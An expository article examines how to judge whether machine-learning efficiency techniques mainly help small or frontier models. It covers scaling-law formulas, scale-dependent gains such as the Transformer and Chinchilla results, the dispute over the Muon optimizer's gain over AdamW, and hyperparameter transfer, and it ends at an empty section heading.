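# Judging whether a machine-learning efficiency technique favors small or frontier models

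## What the question is and who asks it

An efficiency technique in machine learning achieves the same model performance with less compute, memory, data or money. Compute is the arithmetic a computer does to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Researchers regularly publish efficiency techniques, and anyone who reads the paper can use them, including the few companies that train the most capable models with the largest compute budgets (frontier developers). Some researchers therefore want to know, before they publish, whether a technique mostly helps small models and small developers or frontier models and their developers, though they disagree about which answer should worry them.

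### Training, inference and scaling laws

A language model is in effect a very large formula that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that formula, which Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Researchers Care About Small Language Models?* compares to knobs. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions fit a large body of text. Inference is using the finished model to produce output. A developer pays for training once, before anyone uses the model, and for inference with every answer. Google reportedly spent $191 million to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

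More training compute gives better predictions, but at a worsening rate. Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to this pattern. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this one:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is training compute in FLOP and L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The loss can't fall below 1.7, however much compute is used. The part above 1.7 shrinks by about 30 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, so a run of 10^22 FLOP ends at a loss of about 2.12 and a run a thousand times larger ends at about 1.84. Loss is an indirect measure of what a model can do, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny difference in loss may sometimes hide a large difference in ability.

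Developers can raise capabilities by spending more compute or by using more efficient algorithms, which *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calls algorithmic progress. Pruning is a simple example of an efficiency technique. A developer takes a trained model and deletes the parameters that contribute least to its output. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in 1989 that up to 90 percent of a trained network's parameters could be removed without harm. Even for a technique this simple, the description does not settle whom it favors. The pruned model needs less memory and less arithmetic per answer, so the maker of a phone app may be able to fit it on the phone, but a company that serves a giant model to millions of people can prune that model too and answer more requests on the same chips.

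### Three meanings of "small"

"Small" can describe a model, a developer or a machine, and arguments about efficiency often slide from one to another.

A small model has few parameters, but there is no fixed cutoff. Chen and Varoquaux (2024), in *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era*, treat size as relative. BERT, with 110 million parameters, is small beside the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, which is itself small beside GPT-4. Quanta Magazine puts the ceiling for recent small language models at around 10 billion parameters. A small developer has little compute, and "compute-poor" here means having roughly a tenth or less of a frontier developer's compute. A small machine is a laptop, phone or desktop computer used to run a finished model.

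Frontier developers, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have also released small models. In *Local Models Within Reach*, the blogger msuiche (2026) counts Google's Gemma 4 among the models that suit hardware most people already own. A technique that improves every model under 10 billion parameters therefore also improves Google's products.

The mismatch also runs the other way, as a richer company may use more compute to train a smaller model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that works under US limits on chip exports, built DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) cites the model for its much reduced training and inference costs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates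 that DeepSeek-V3's successor, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that gpt-oss-120B, from the richer OpenAI, took about 5 × 10^24 with less than a fifth as many parameters.

Owners of small machines may never train a model. They download an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, and someone else has paid for the training. A technique that lets a laptop run a better model helps the laptop's owner without making them a model developer.

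The finding can depend on how "small" is defined. Gundlach and colleagues ask whether "meek" models, those trained or run with limited resources, are catching up with the best. When they compared the best model overall with the best one priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens, the gap on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, closed quickly. When they compared models by parameter count instead, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow, though they call those data inconclusive. A model with a low price per token may be a frontier developer's own cheaper product, so convergence on price is weak evidence that small developers are catching up.

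### Why people ask

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, who work at Inria, Hugging Face and Signal, want research to turn away from ever larger models and toward ones that run on widely available hardware at moderate cost. Much of their case rests on what applications need. They report that a model of about 1 GB does well at marking out organs in medical images, and that in a study of epilepsy patients deep learning predicted seizure outcomes no better than logistic regression, a statistical method that any computer can run. Chen and Varoquaux add that smaller, shallower models tend to be easier to interpret, which matters where a doctor or a financial analyst has to understand a decision. That argument is good for logistic regression but much weaker for a language model with eight billion parameters, which is still too large for anyone to read through. Such a model is easier to inspect only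 in the more modest sense that a university group can afford to run it, look inside and repeat the experiment.

Some people want efficiency research to improve small models without speeding up progress on the largest ones. The idea resembles the proposal by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, to accelerate technology that improves the ability to defend over technology that causes harm. This is difficult because developers use small models to build large ones. Chen and Varoquaux describe DoReMi, a method that uses a model with 280 million parameters to set the weights of different kinds of training text for a model with 8 billion. The larger model then reaches its baseline accuracy 2.6 times faster.

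People who worry about concentrated power care about who controls AI systems, whatever their size. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, writes that a handful of private companies increasingly decide who can work at the frontier and on what. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade some of its product's responses to users who appeared to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticized it. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but he argues that safety comes from correcting errors, which requires many people to have access. Varoquaux and colleagues share the worry about concentrated power and cite prices of up to $40,000 for one Nvidia H100 chip and tens to hundreds of millions of dollars to rent the compute for a large model.

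Efficiency is at best part of Konwinski's remedy. He wants a research commons with frontier-scale compute. He concedes that it would still have less money than the largest labs, but he hopes that scarcity would push its researchers toward better architectures. His comparison with the open protocols of the early internet is limited, because copying a protocol costs almost nothing, while training a frontier model costs billions by his own account. His concern still gives a usable standard, by which a method that let a university train a large model would matter far more than a better small model from Google.

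That same method would alarm Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22 and restrict some research. They say they are "not excited about" the research limits, but defend them with a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that now takes a 10^24 FLOP run would drop below the 10^22 monitoring threshold in a little over four years. If the trend continued, they argue, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centers would no longer be enough. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes a similar argument about compute thresholds and favors restricting only research that raises general AI capabilities.

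An average of threefold a year is a poor guide to any single technique, however. Scher and colleagues note that progress is uneven. On one estimate, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, which is roughly two years of progress at the average rate. Much of the danger they describe may come from a few such innovations, and a reviewer cannot assume that an ordinary paper describes one of them.

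Others fear proliferation less. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, expect the largest investors to encounter most dangerous capabilities first and poorer groups to reproduce them after a short interval. Governments could use the interval to prepare, and the leaders could use their stronger models to build defenses, such as tools that find software flaws before attackers do. Heim and Pilz are less hopeful about biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defense. They also note that some hazardous specialized models may need little compute, in which case the interval would give no protection. Adam Gleave, in the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, welcomes capable open-weight models because they spread power and give independent researchers something to study, but he warns that people who intend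 misuse will choose whichever model is easiest to abuse.

### Relative and absolute help

A technique can easily help small developers more than frontier developers while still giving frontier developers something they want. Showing that it helps frontier developers therefore doesn't settle which side it helps more, which requires comparing the two gains.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a technique has a compute-equivalent gain of 3 for a compute-poor developer, meaning the old method would need three times the compute to match the new one, and a gain of 1.5 for a frontier developer. The compute-poor developer trains with 10^22 FLOP and the frontier developer with 10^25. Under the scaling law above, the compute-poor developer's loss falls from about 2.12 to 2.05 and the frontier developer's from about 1.84 to 1.83. The gap between them narrows from 0.27 to 0.22, so the technique favors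 the small side. The frontier developer still improves as much as it would have with a 50 percent larger compute budget.

Falling training costs have two effects. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Heim and Pilz, because of both cheaper hardware and better algorithms. By 2021, someone with $5 could train that classifier, and someone with $1,000 could buy about two hundred times as much training as it required. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown call the wider availability an access effect and the better result on an unchanged budget a performance effect.

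The answers to the two questions can also diverge over time. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, showed that a few graphics processors (GPUs) could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors. Varoquaux and colleagues observe that later developers used far more GPUs and trained for longer, even though AlexNet might have been expected to open AI training to everybody. Cheaper training was only one cause, since investment in AI also rose for other reasons. Even so, a reviewer in 2012 who asked only which side gained more could reasonably have answered "graduate students" and missed what the largest companies would later do with the same method.

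A reviewer therefore has to choose the question before gathering evidence, because different motives call for different questions. Anyone who wants the largest systems not to speed up needs to know the absolute gain at the frontier, and the invented technique fails that test. Applied strictly, the test would block a great many techniques, so its supporters also have to say how much frontier gain they would tolerate. Anyone who worries about concentrated power needs to know the gap between developers, and the same technique passes that test. Neither number is enough for people who fear proliferation. They need to know what level of capability a compute-poor developer or a laptop owner can now reach, and whether that includes anything dangerous. A technique that helped the frontier ten times as much as anyone else would still fail their test if it meant a small group could afford to design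 a pathogen.

Much the same facts matter whichever question the reviewer picks. These include whether the gain grows or shrinks as training compute rises, whether it applies to training or inference, and whether it helps local machines in particular. They also include whether the technique saves data, and whether it makes small experiments cheaper and so speeds up frontier research indirectly. It also matters whether frontier developers already know the technique, because publication may then give them nothing new.

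## Measuring how a gain changes with scale

A paper on an efficiency technique often gives a single compute-equivalent gain, measured at whatever scale the researchers could afford. A reviewer needs at least two, one for a compute-poor developer and one for a frontier developer. The difference between them is the technique's scale asymmetry, and finding it requires working out how the gain changes with compute.

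### The gain as a function

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat the gain as a function of compute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If the old method needs compute C to reach a certain loss and the new method needs C/f(C), the gain at C is f(C). The paper shares three authors with the study of "meek" models.

Scaling laws turn this definition into a formula. Let the old method's loss be E + a·C^(−α) and the new method's E + a'·C^(−α'). E is the loss floor, the coefficient a sets the height of the curve above it, and the exponent α sets how fast the curve falls. Both methods have the same floor here, so it cancels when the two losses are equal:

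a · C^(−α) = a' · (C/f(C))^(−α')

Dividing by a' and raising both sides to the power −1/α' gives C/f(C) = (a/a')^(−1/α') · C^(α/α'). Solving for f(C) then gives

f(C) = (a/a')^(1/α') · C^(1 − α/α')

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. Otherwise, the gain grows with compute if the new method has the larger exponent and shrinks if it has the smaller one.

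Small differences in the exponent have a large effect on the gain when compute varies by many orders of magnitude. Take α = 0.05 and α' = 0.06, with a gain of 2 at 10^18 FLOP. The power of C in the formula is then 1 − 5/6, or 1/6, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^(1/6), about 1.47. After eight such increases, at 10^26 FLOP, the gain is about 43. At about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP the gain is 1, and below that the new method is worse than the old one. The gain is therefore far larger for a frontier run than for a student's experiment, but a frontier developer's advantage over its nearest followers is fairly modest, since a developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute still gets about two thirds of the frontier's gain.

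In this definition, C is the old method's compute. A developer who adopts the new method and still uses 10^26 FLOP will want to know how much compute the old method would need to match the result. In the example, the old method would need about 91 times as much, whereas f(10^26) was 43. The two numbers are the same when the gain is constant, which may be why papers often don't specify which one they mean.

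### From the LSTM to the Transformer

By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which algorithms were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a working system with an older one and measure the effect. Starting from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The modern activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and the modern way of encoding word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Moving the normalization step, which rescales the numbers inside the network, from after each layer's main operation to before it reduced compute by a factor of 1.87. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5 percent difference.

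These gains did not multiply. When the researchers reversed four of the changes together to recreate a 2017-style Transformer, the separate results predicted a combined gain of 3.55 for the modern version, but they measured 1.33. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older architecture that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. The separate gains predicted 21.7, and the measured gain was 7.9. The researchers explain that components suit one another, so an old component does worse in a modern model than it did in its original one. They also found that papers proposing an innovation report significantly larger gains than later papers that test it alongside others. Both findings give a reviewer reason to discount a headline gain.

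In one study, researchers trained Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size on the same web text, then fitted a power law to the best results of each family. With the loss floor set at 1.9, the exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and the fitted curves imply a factor of around 25 at a loss of 4.4.

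The 2017-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern version. Gundlach and colleagues treat the later improvements as independent of scale, and the difference is certainly small beside the LSTM gap. Taken at face value, though, it would roughly double the modern version's advantage between 10^17 and 10^25 FLOP, which is worth knowing for a reviewer looking at one modest technique.

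### The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws

They calculated their other scale-dependent gain, which comes from how a developer divides a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into size, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, whose work is usually called Chinchilla after their model, found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. Later researchers traced much of the error in Kaplan's result to the small models behind it, including how his team counted their parameters.

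Gundlach and colleagues assume that the Chinchilla formula for loss is correct and calculate how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan instead. The factor is about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, almost exactly 1 at 10^19, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. Switching to Chinchilla takes no extra compute, and the gain is about five times as large at 10^24 FLOP as at 10^22. But a researcher who had tested the switch at 10^16 and 10^19 FLOP would have seen the gain shrink with scale and concluded that it favored small models. A researcher with only two measurements can get the direction wrong because the formula for f(C) assumes simple power laws, and a real gain may not follow one.

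The Chinchilla formula is also an uncertain standard. *Skaling* (2026) tested several scaling laws by fitting them to low-compute training runs and using them to predict high-compute ones. The Chinchilla form had an average error of 3.47 percent for models near the best balance of size and data, its worst region, compared with 0.88 percent for the paper's own law. At low losses, a difference of a few percent in loss can correspond to a severalfold change in compute.

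Gundlach and colleagues add a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, and extrapolate to a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM at the compute frontier of 2023. They attribute 88 percent of this gain to scale-dependent changes. Because gains multiply, the 88 percent is a share of the logarithm of the total. The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction together contribute a factor of about 1,300, and everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones.

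### How far the extrapolation holds

The experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, and the 2023 frontier in this calculation is about 1.3 × 10^22. The paper's first version extrapolated the curves to 10^23 FLOP, which a review by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, called heroic. Extrapolating that far is risky partly because, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains, uncertainty about an exponent adds uncertainty to a forecast in proportion to the logarithm of its distance from the measured runs. In the worked example, an error of 0.002 in α' would put the gain at 10^26 FLOP anywhere from 25 to 71.

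Gundlach and colleagues ran this kind of check by changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 percent in each direction. When they kept the altered curve passing through its measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. They reasonably prefer the first method, because the second also changes losses they had measured. Even with the first method, the high end of the range is 74 times the low end. The gain also depends on which model's compute is counted. Their published fits put the 2017-style Transformer's gain over the LSTM at about 1,400 if 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is the Transformer's budget, but only about 230 if it is the LSTM's, as the definition of f(C) requires.

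A bigger worry is that the LSTM may not have been tuned well enough for a fair comparison. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied Transformers of 4 to 34 million parameters, almost the same range, and found them very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that a researcher chooses before training. They could see no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, but got an accurate one with 256. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each size in short trial runs and kept most other settings fixed. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the LSTM's gap or even change its exponent, and that very little research exists on how to scale LSTMs.

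Their LSTM is also a plain one-layer network from before Transformers. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares Transformers with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, and finds that the best models of both kinds at each compute budget fall close to a single line relating size to performance. A large gain over the old LSTM is therefore no evidence of a similar gain over every architecture that reads text sequentially.

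The derivation of f(C) assumes that both methods have the same floor, E, and far from the data this assumption can decide the result. If the new method had a higher floor, then beyond some budget it could never match the old one, and the gain would be undefined. Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared Transformers that normalize before each layer's main operation with Transformers that normalize after it. Normalizing first worked better at the sizes they tested, and it stayed ahead in the forecast when the two designs shared a floor. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the forecast order eventually reversed. Their estimates of the floor varied so much from sample to sample that a long extrapolation amounted to comparing noise.

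The finding that Transformers improve relative to plain LSTMs as compute rises still stands. But the 88 percent depends on a long extrapolation, and the figure of 3,360 is not a measurement.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) did a better job of measuring the gain from a newer technique in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They began training a Transformer with fewer layers and copied some of them partway through to make the model deeper. The gain over a standard Transformer rose from 1.30 at 10^18 FLOP to 1.55 at 10^20. They tuned every architecture separately, which was essential because a related design lost its advantage in the exponent when they reused the standard Transformer's settings. They then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the compute of any run in the fit, and its loss was slightly lower than predicted.

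They did not train a standard Transformer at that larger budget, so their gain of 1.8 there still relies on a forecast for the old method. Their projection of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP relies on forecasts for both methods and on the assumption that both have the same floor. If it is right, the gain grows by about 11 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, and a developer with a tenth of the frontier's budget would get a gain of about 2.4. The technique is scale-dependent and slightly favors the frontier.

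### Advances that need compute and advances that don't

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps at high compute but does little, or even harm, at low compute. They tested this distinction on nanoGPT, a small open implementation of GPT-2, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two of their techniques, multi-query attention and sparse attention, reduce the computation or memory a model uses to relate tokens to one another. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic as standard attention while moving less data on the chip, so it saves time but hardly any FLOP.

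| Technique | Class | Gain at about 50M parameters | Gain at about 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three combined | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

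Sanderson and colleagues take these results as support for their classes. The techniques they call dependent partly support them, since they did badly in the smaller model and less badly in the larger, though their gains stayed below 1 in both. The techniques they call independent fit the theory less well. If f(C) were constant, their combined gain would be the same in both models, but it was almost half as large in the larger one. By the definition of f(C), these techniques are scale-dependent too, and they would favor small models if the trend continued.

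That trend is weak evidence, because the two sizes differ by only about a factor of two and training stopped at 50,000 steps, while the full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge. Two of the gains are also hard to reconcile with the paper's losses. In the larger model, multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline within the same number of steps, which should give a gain of at least 1 under the stated definition.

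The classes rest mostly on case studies. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer, based on the translation results in the paper that introduced it. Josephson, a co-author, explains in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the team was guided partly by whether techniques had appeared only in the largest models or in models of all sizes. Adoption is a useful hint, but a technique can be common in large models for reasons unrelated to training compute. Multi-query attention, for example, is used there mainly because it saves memory at inference. So a reviewer who reads "compute-dependent" in a paper still needs to ask for the numbers.

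### Progress compared with what?

When a gain over an older method depends on scale, the choice of older method can determine whether any progress is measured. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, illustrates this with a hypothetical in which developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, then train larger Transformers until 2025 without inventing anything new. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times greater at the 2025 scale, anyone who measures against the LSTM will record a further tenfold improvement in algorithms since 2018, even though the algorithms did not change.

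Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with a series of growing mixture-of-experts models. The models' gain over an LSTM rises by well over 50% a year because they keep getting larger, but their gain over an ordinary Transformer does not rise, because the researchers assume it is a constant 2.

This bears on the threefold yearly fall in compute needs that Scher and colleagues cite to support restricting research. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if past gains came largely from scaling up a few techniques, a developer with a fixed budget would have improved more slowly than threefold a year. A cap on compute would then stay effective for longer, and restricting research would be less necessary. This argument is good for pretraining loss but weaker for gains from better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for much of the measured progress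 and which these experiments left out.

For a single technique, the right reference is whatever each developer would otherwise use today. A very large gain over an LSTM is irrelevant to anyone who already trains Transformers. The reference may differ between developers if the compute-poor developer works from an older public recipe and the frontier developer has a better one.

### Loss and ability after reinforcement learning

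These gains all concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers usually go on to fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Pretraining loss is therefore only an indirect measure of the finished model's ability.

Decent evidence supports using loss as a stand-in for task performance. Lourie and colleagues found that models with equal loss did about equally well on several simple tasks, regardless of which of two designs they used, but warn that this relation no longer holds if the training data changes. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that pretraining loss also helps to predict reward after reinforcement learning. Across 36 fine-tuned models, pretraining loss tracked pass@k,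 the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that a base model's pass@k generally rises and falls with its pass@k after reinforcement learning.

Other experiments have found reversals. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), more rounds of fine-tuning on the same examples raised a model's score at first but sometimes made the model worse after reinforcement learning. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a series of checkpoints in which the one with the best single-attempt score before reinforcement learning did worst after it. These results show that a reviewer can't judge a fine-tuning technique by the model's score before reinforcement learning. They don't show that pretraining loss is misleading, because both reversals arose in fine-tuning.

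Even if loss perfectly predicted ability, we couldn't be sure how a gain changes with scale, because reinforcement learning itself may work better at some scales than at others. Forethought points out that researchers have a clean function from compute to pretraining loss, but none from compute to the gain from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to strengthen, so it may do almost nothing for a model that rarely succeeds. A technique that improves pretraining equally for everyone could therefore matter most to a compute-poor developer whose model is just short of succeeding often enough for reinforcement learning to help, or it could do nothing for a developer whose model is far short of that.

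Researchers can extrapolate benchmark scores directly instead of using a stand-in. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports average errors below 3 percentage points when predicting accuracy at up to 6.7 times the compute of the runs in the fit. That is a good result, but 6.7 times is less than the tenfold gap between even the best-equipped compute-poor developer and the frontier.

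### What a paper has to report

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that they often leave out details that others would need to reproduce the results, and it offers authors a checklist. Judging asymmetry takes somewhat different information:

- the gain at three or more well-separated compute budgets, with a statement of whether each budget belongs to the old method or the new one;
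- the baseline, and why a developer today would use it;
- how many settings the researchers tried for each method at each size, since a neglected baseline can create or hide a trend;
- the fitted exponents, coefficients and floors with their uncertainty, and the forecast both with a shared floor and with separate ones;
- a test of both methods at a budget well above those in the fit, with repeated runs where the researchers can afford them;
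- results on tasks as well as loss, after reinforcement learning if the technique affects later training.

A reviewer can use these to calculate a range for the gain at, say, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP. If the ranges overlap heavily, the paper has not shown whether the technique favors small or frontier models. If a paper reports the gain at only one scale, the reviewer should record the asymmetry as unknown instead of assuming that the gain is constant.

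## Predicting from small experiments how a gain will scale

Almost nobody can afford to train the same model twice at 10^25 FLOP to measure a gain, so forecasts for frontier developers nearly always start from much smaller runs. A forecast that gets the size of a gain wrong can still help a reviewer if it correctly predicts whether the gain grows or shrinks with compute. But researchers have disagreed about even this for well-studied techniques. The advantage of Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters, seemed constant at first, then seemed to shrink, then seemed constant again. Mixture of experts seemed to lose its advantage in large models, but later experiments found that the advantage grew.

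### How Muon reached trillion-parameter models

An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's parameters at each step of training. It uses the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of past gradients and rescales the change to each parameter separately. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed an optimizer that treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. It also averages gradients, but then adjusts the averaged matrix so that the matrix acts about equally strongly in every direction instead of mostly in a few. Computing this adjustment exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Two related optimizers, Shampoo and SOAP, also work on whole matrices but store more information about past gradients.

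The Muon optimizer came out of the Modded NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible. Jordan and colleagues report that Muon improved the speed record for matching the smallest GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35 and trained a model to the level of the largest GPT-2 for $175 of compute. The blogger varunneal quotes Jordan as saying of new optimizers, "I only trust speedruns." His trust in them is reasonable, because a contestant has to beat a recipe that other contestants have already tuned heavily, whereas researchers writing a paper choose their own baseline. But a contest at one small size can't show how a gain changes with scale.

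Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI applied Muon to larger models in 2025. According to *MuonAll* (2025), they added AdamW's weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, and adjusted the size of the updates. They then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonshot later used a variant of Muon for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as other large models trained with Muon. These companies evidently thought the optimizer was worth using at scale, but one can't tell from a finished model how much compute AdamW would have needed to match it.

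### The dispute over Muon's gain

Liu and colleagues reported that Muon was twice as efficient as AdamW at every model size from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that weak baselines explained many such claims. They took an AdamW recipe that several optimizer papers had borrowed from GPT-3 and changed only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. This made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters.

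One study compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Each model trained on one to eight times the amount of text the Chinchilla study recommends, about 20 tokens per parameter. To tune each optimizer, the researchers varied one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. No optimizer had a gain over AdamW of more than 1.4 times. The gains of the best ones, including Muon, fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, and a curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

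The largest run in the study behind that forecast used only about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. A reviewer who accepted the forecast would conclude that Muon favors small models and gives frontier developers nothing. But three months later, Qiu, Chen and colleagues trained models with the same widths and depths and found no decline in Muon's gain (*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, 2025).

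| Study | Parameters | How the largest models got their settings | Muon's gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.4 to 1.5 billion | matched the size of AdamW's updates | about 2 throughout |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.1 to 1.2 billion | curves fitted to tuned smaller runs | up to 1.4, falling to about 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues, own rules | 0.19 to 1.4 billion | a separate scaling rule for each optimizer | about 1.4 throughout |
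| Qiu and colleagues, AdamW's rule | 0.19 to 1.4 billion | AdamW's scaling rule applied to Muon | below 1.1 at 1.4 billion |

The last two rows come from the same team and differ only in the rule for carrying settings from the small model to the large one.

### Hyperparameter transfer

Searching for the best settings on a very large model takes too much compute, so developers tune a small model and adjust the settings by rule as they scale up, a method called hyperparameter transfer. Qiu and colleagues tuned each optimizer extensively on a model with 190 million parameters, then worked out how the learning rate should change with the model's width, or how many numbers each layer uses to represent a token.

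One training step should change a layer's output by about the same amount at every width. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and the optimizer changes W by ηQ, where η is the learning rate and Q is the update. The output then changes by ηQx, and the number of terms summed in each entry of Qx equals the layer's width. AdamW keeps the entries of Q about the same size at every width, and they are correlated with the entries of x, so the terms add instead of canceling. Qx therefore grows in proportion to width, and η has to fall in proportion to 1/width to compensate. Muon already limits how much the update matrix as a whole can change a layer's output, so η should stay the same across widths in the hidden layers.

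Qiu and colleagues found by experiment that the fraction by which weight decay shrinks the parameters at each step should fall as 1/width for every optimizer they tested. AdamW users often get this scaling automatically, because common software multiplies the decay by the learning rate, which already falls as width grows. Muon's learning rate doesn't fall with width, so its decay is too strong in wide models unless someone lowers it separately.

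The largest model in these comparisons is only three times as wide as the smallest, but dividing Muon's learning rate by three, as AdamW's rule requires, removed most of Muon's advantage. This is because loss falls very slowly with compute. With an exponent of 0.05, which Qiu and colleagues cite as a low estimate, a loss 1.2 percent too high is equivalent to wasting about a fifth of the compute, which reduces a gain of 1.4 to 1.1. If the settings are right for the small model but drift further from the best values as the model grows, the waste grows too, and a constant gain appears to shrink.

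Wen and colleagues avoided this exact mistake by tuning every optimizer separately on models up to 520 million parameters. But at 1.2 billion parameters they searched for the best settings only for AdamW, where the settings they had predicted gave a loss within 0.003 of the lowest. In the later rounds of tuning, for Muon they adjusted only the learning rate, because early runs suggested that its other settings could stay fixed, while for AdamW they also adjusted weight decay, batch size and warmup. Qiu and colleagues tried doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay of their larger models for all four optimizers they compared, and none of these changes helped.

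Other differences between the studies don't explain the decline well, because Wen and colleagues used more text per parameter and larger batches, both of which should have helped Muon. Poor settings are therefore the most likely reason for at least part of the decline, and Muon's gain is probably close to constant up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Transfer rules can also fail. When Qiu and colleagues tested theirs on models from 128 to 4,096 units wide, the best learning rate for SOAP and some versions of Shampoo still changed with width, because the derivation assumes an infinitely wide model. Splitting each matrix into blocks of fixed size largely solved the problem. They also warn that their learning-rate rule may need correcting when width grows more than tenfold.

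### Muon at larger scale

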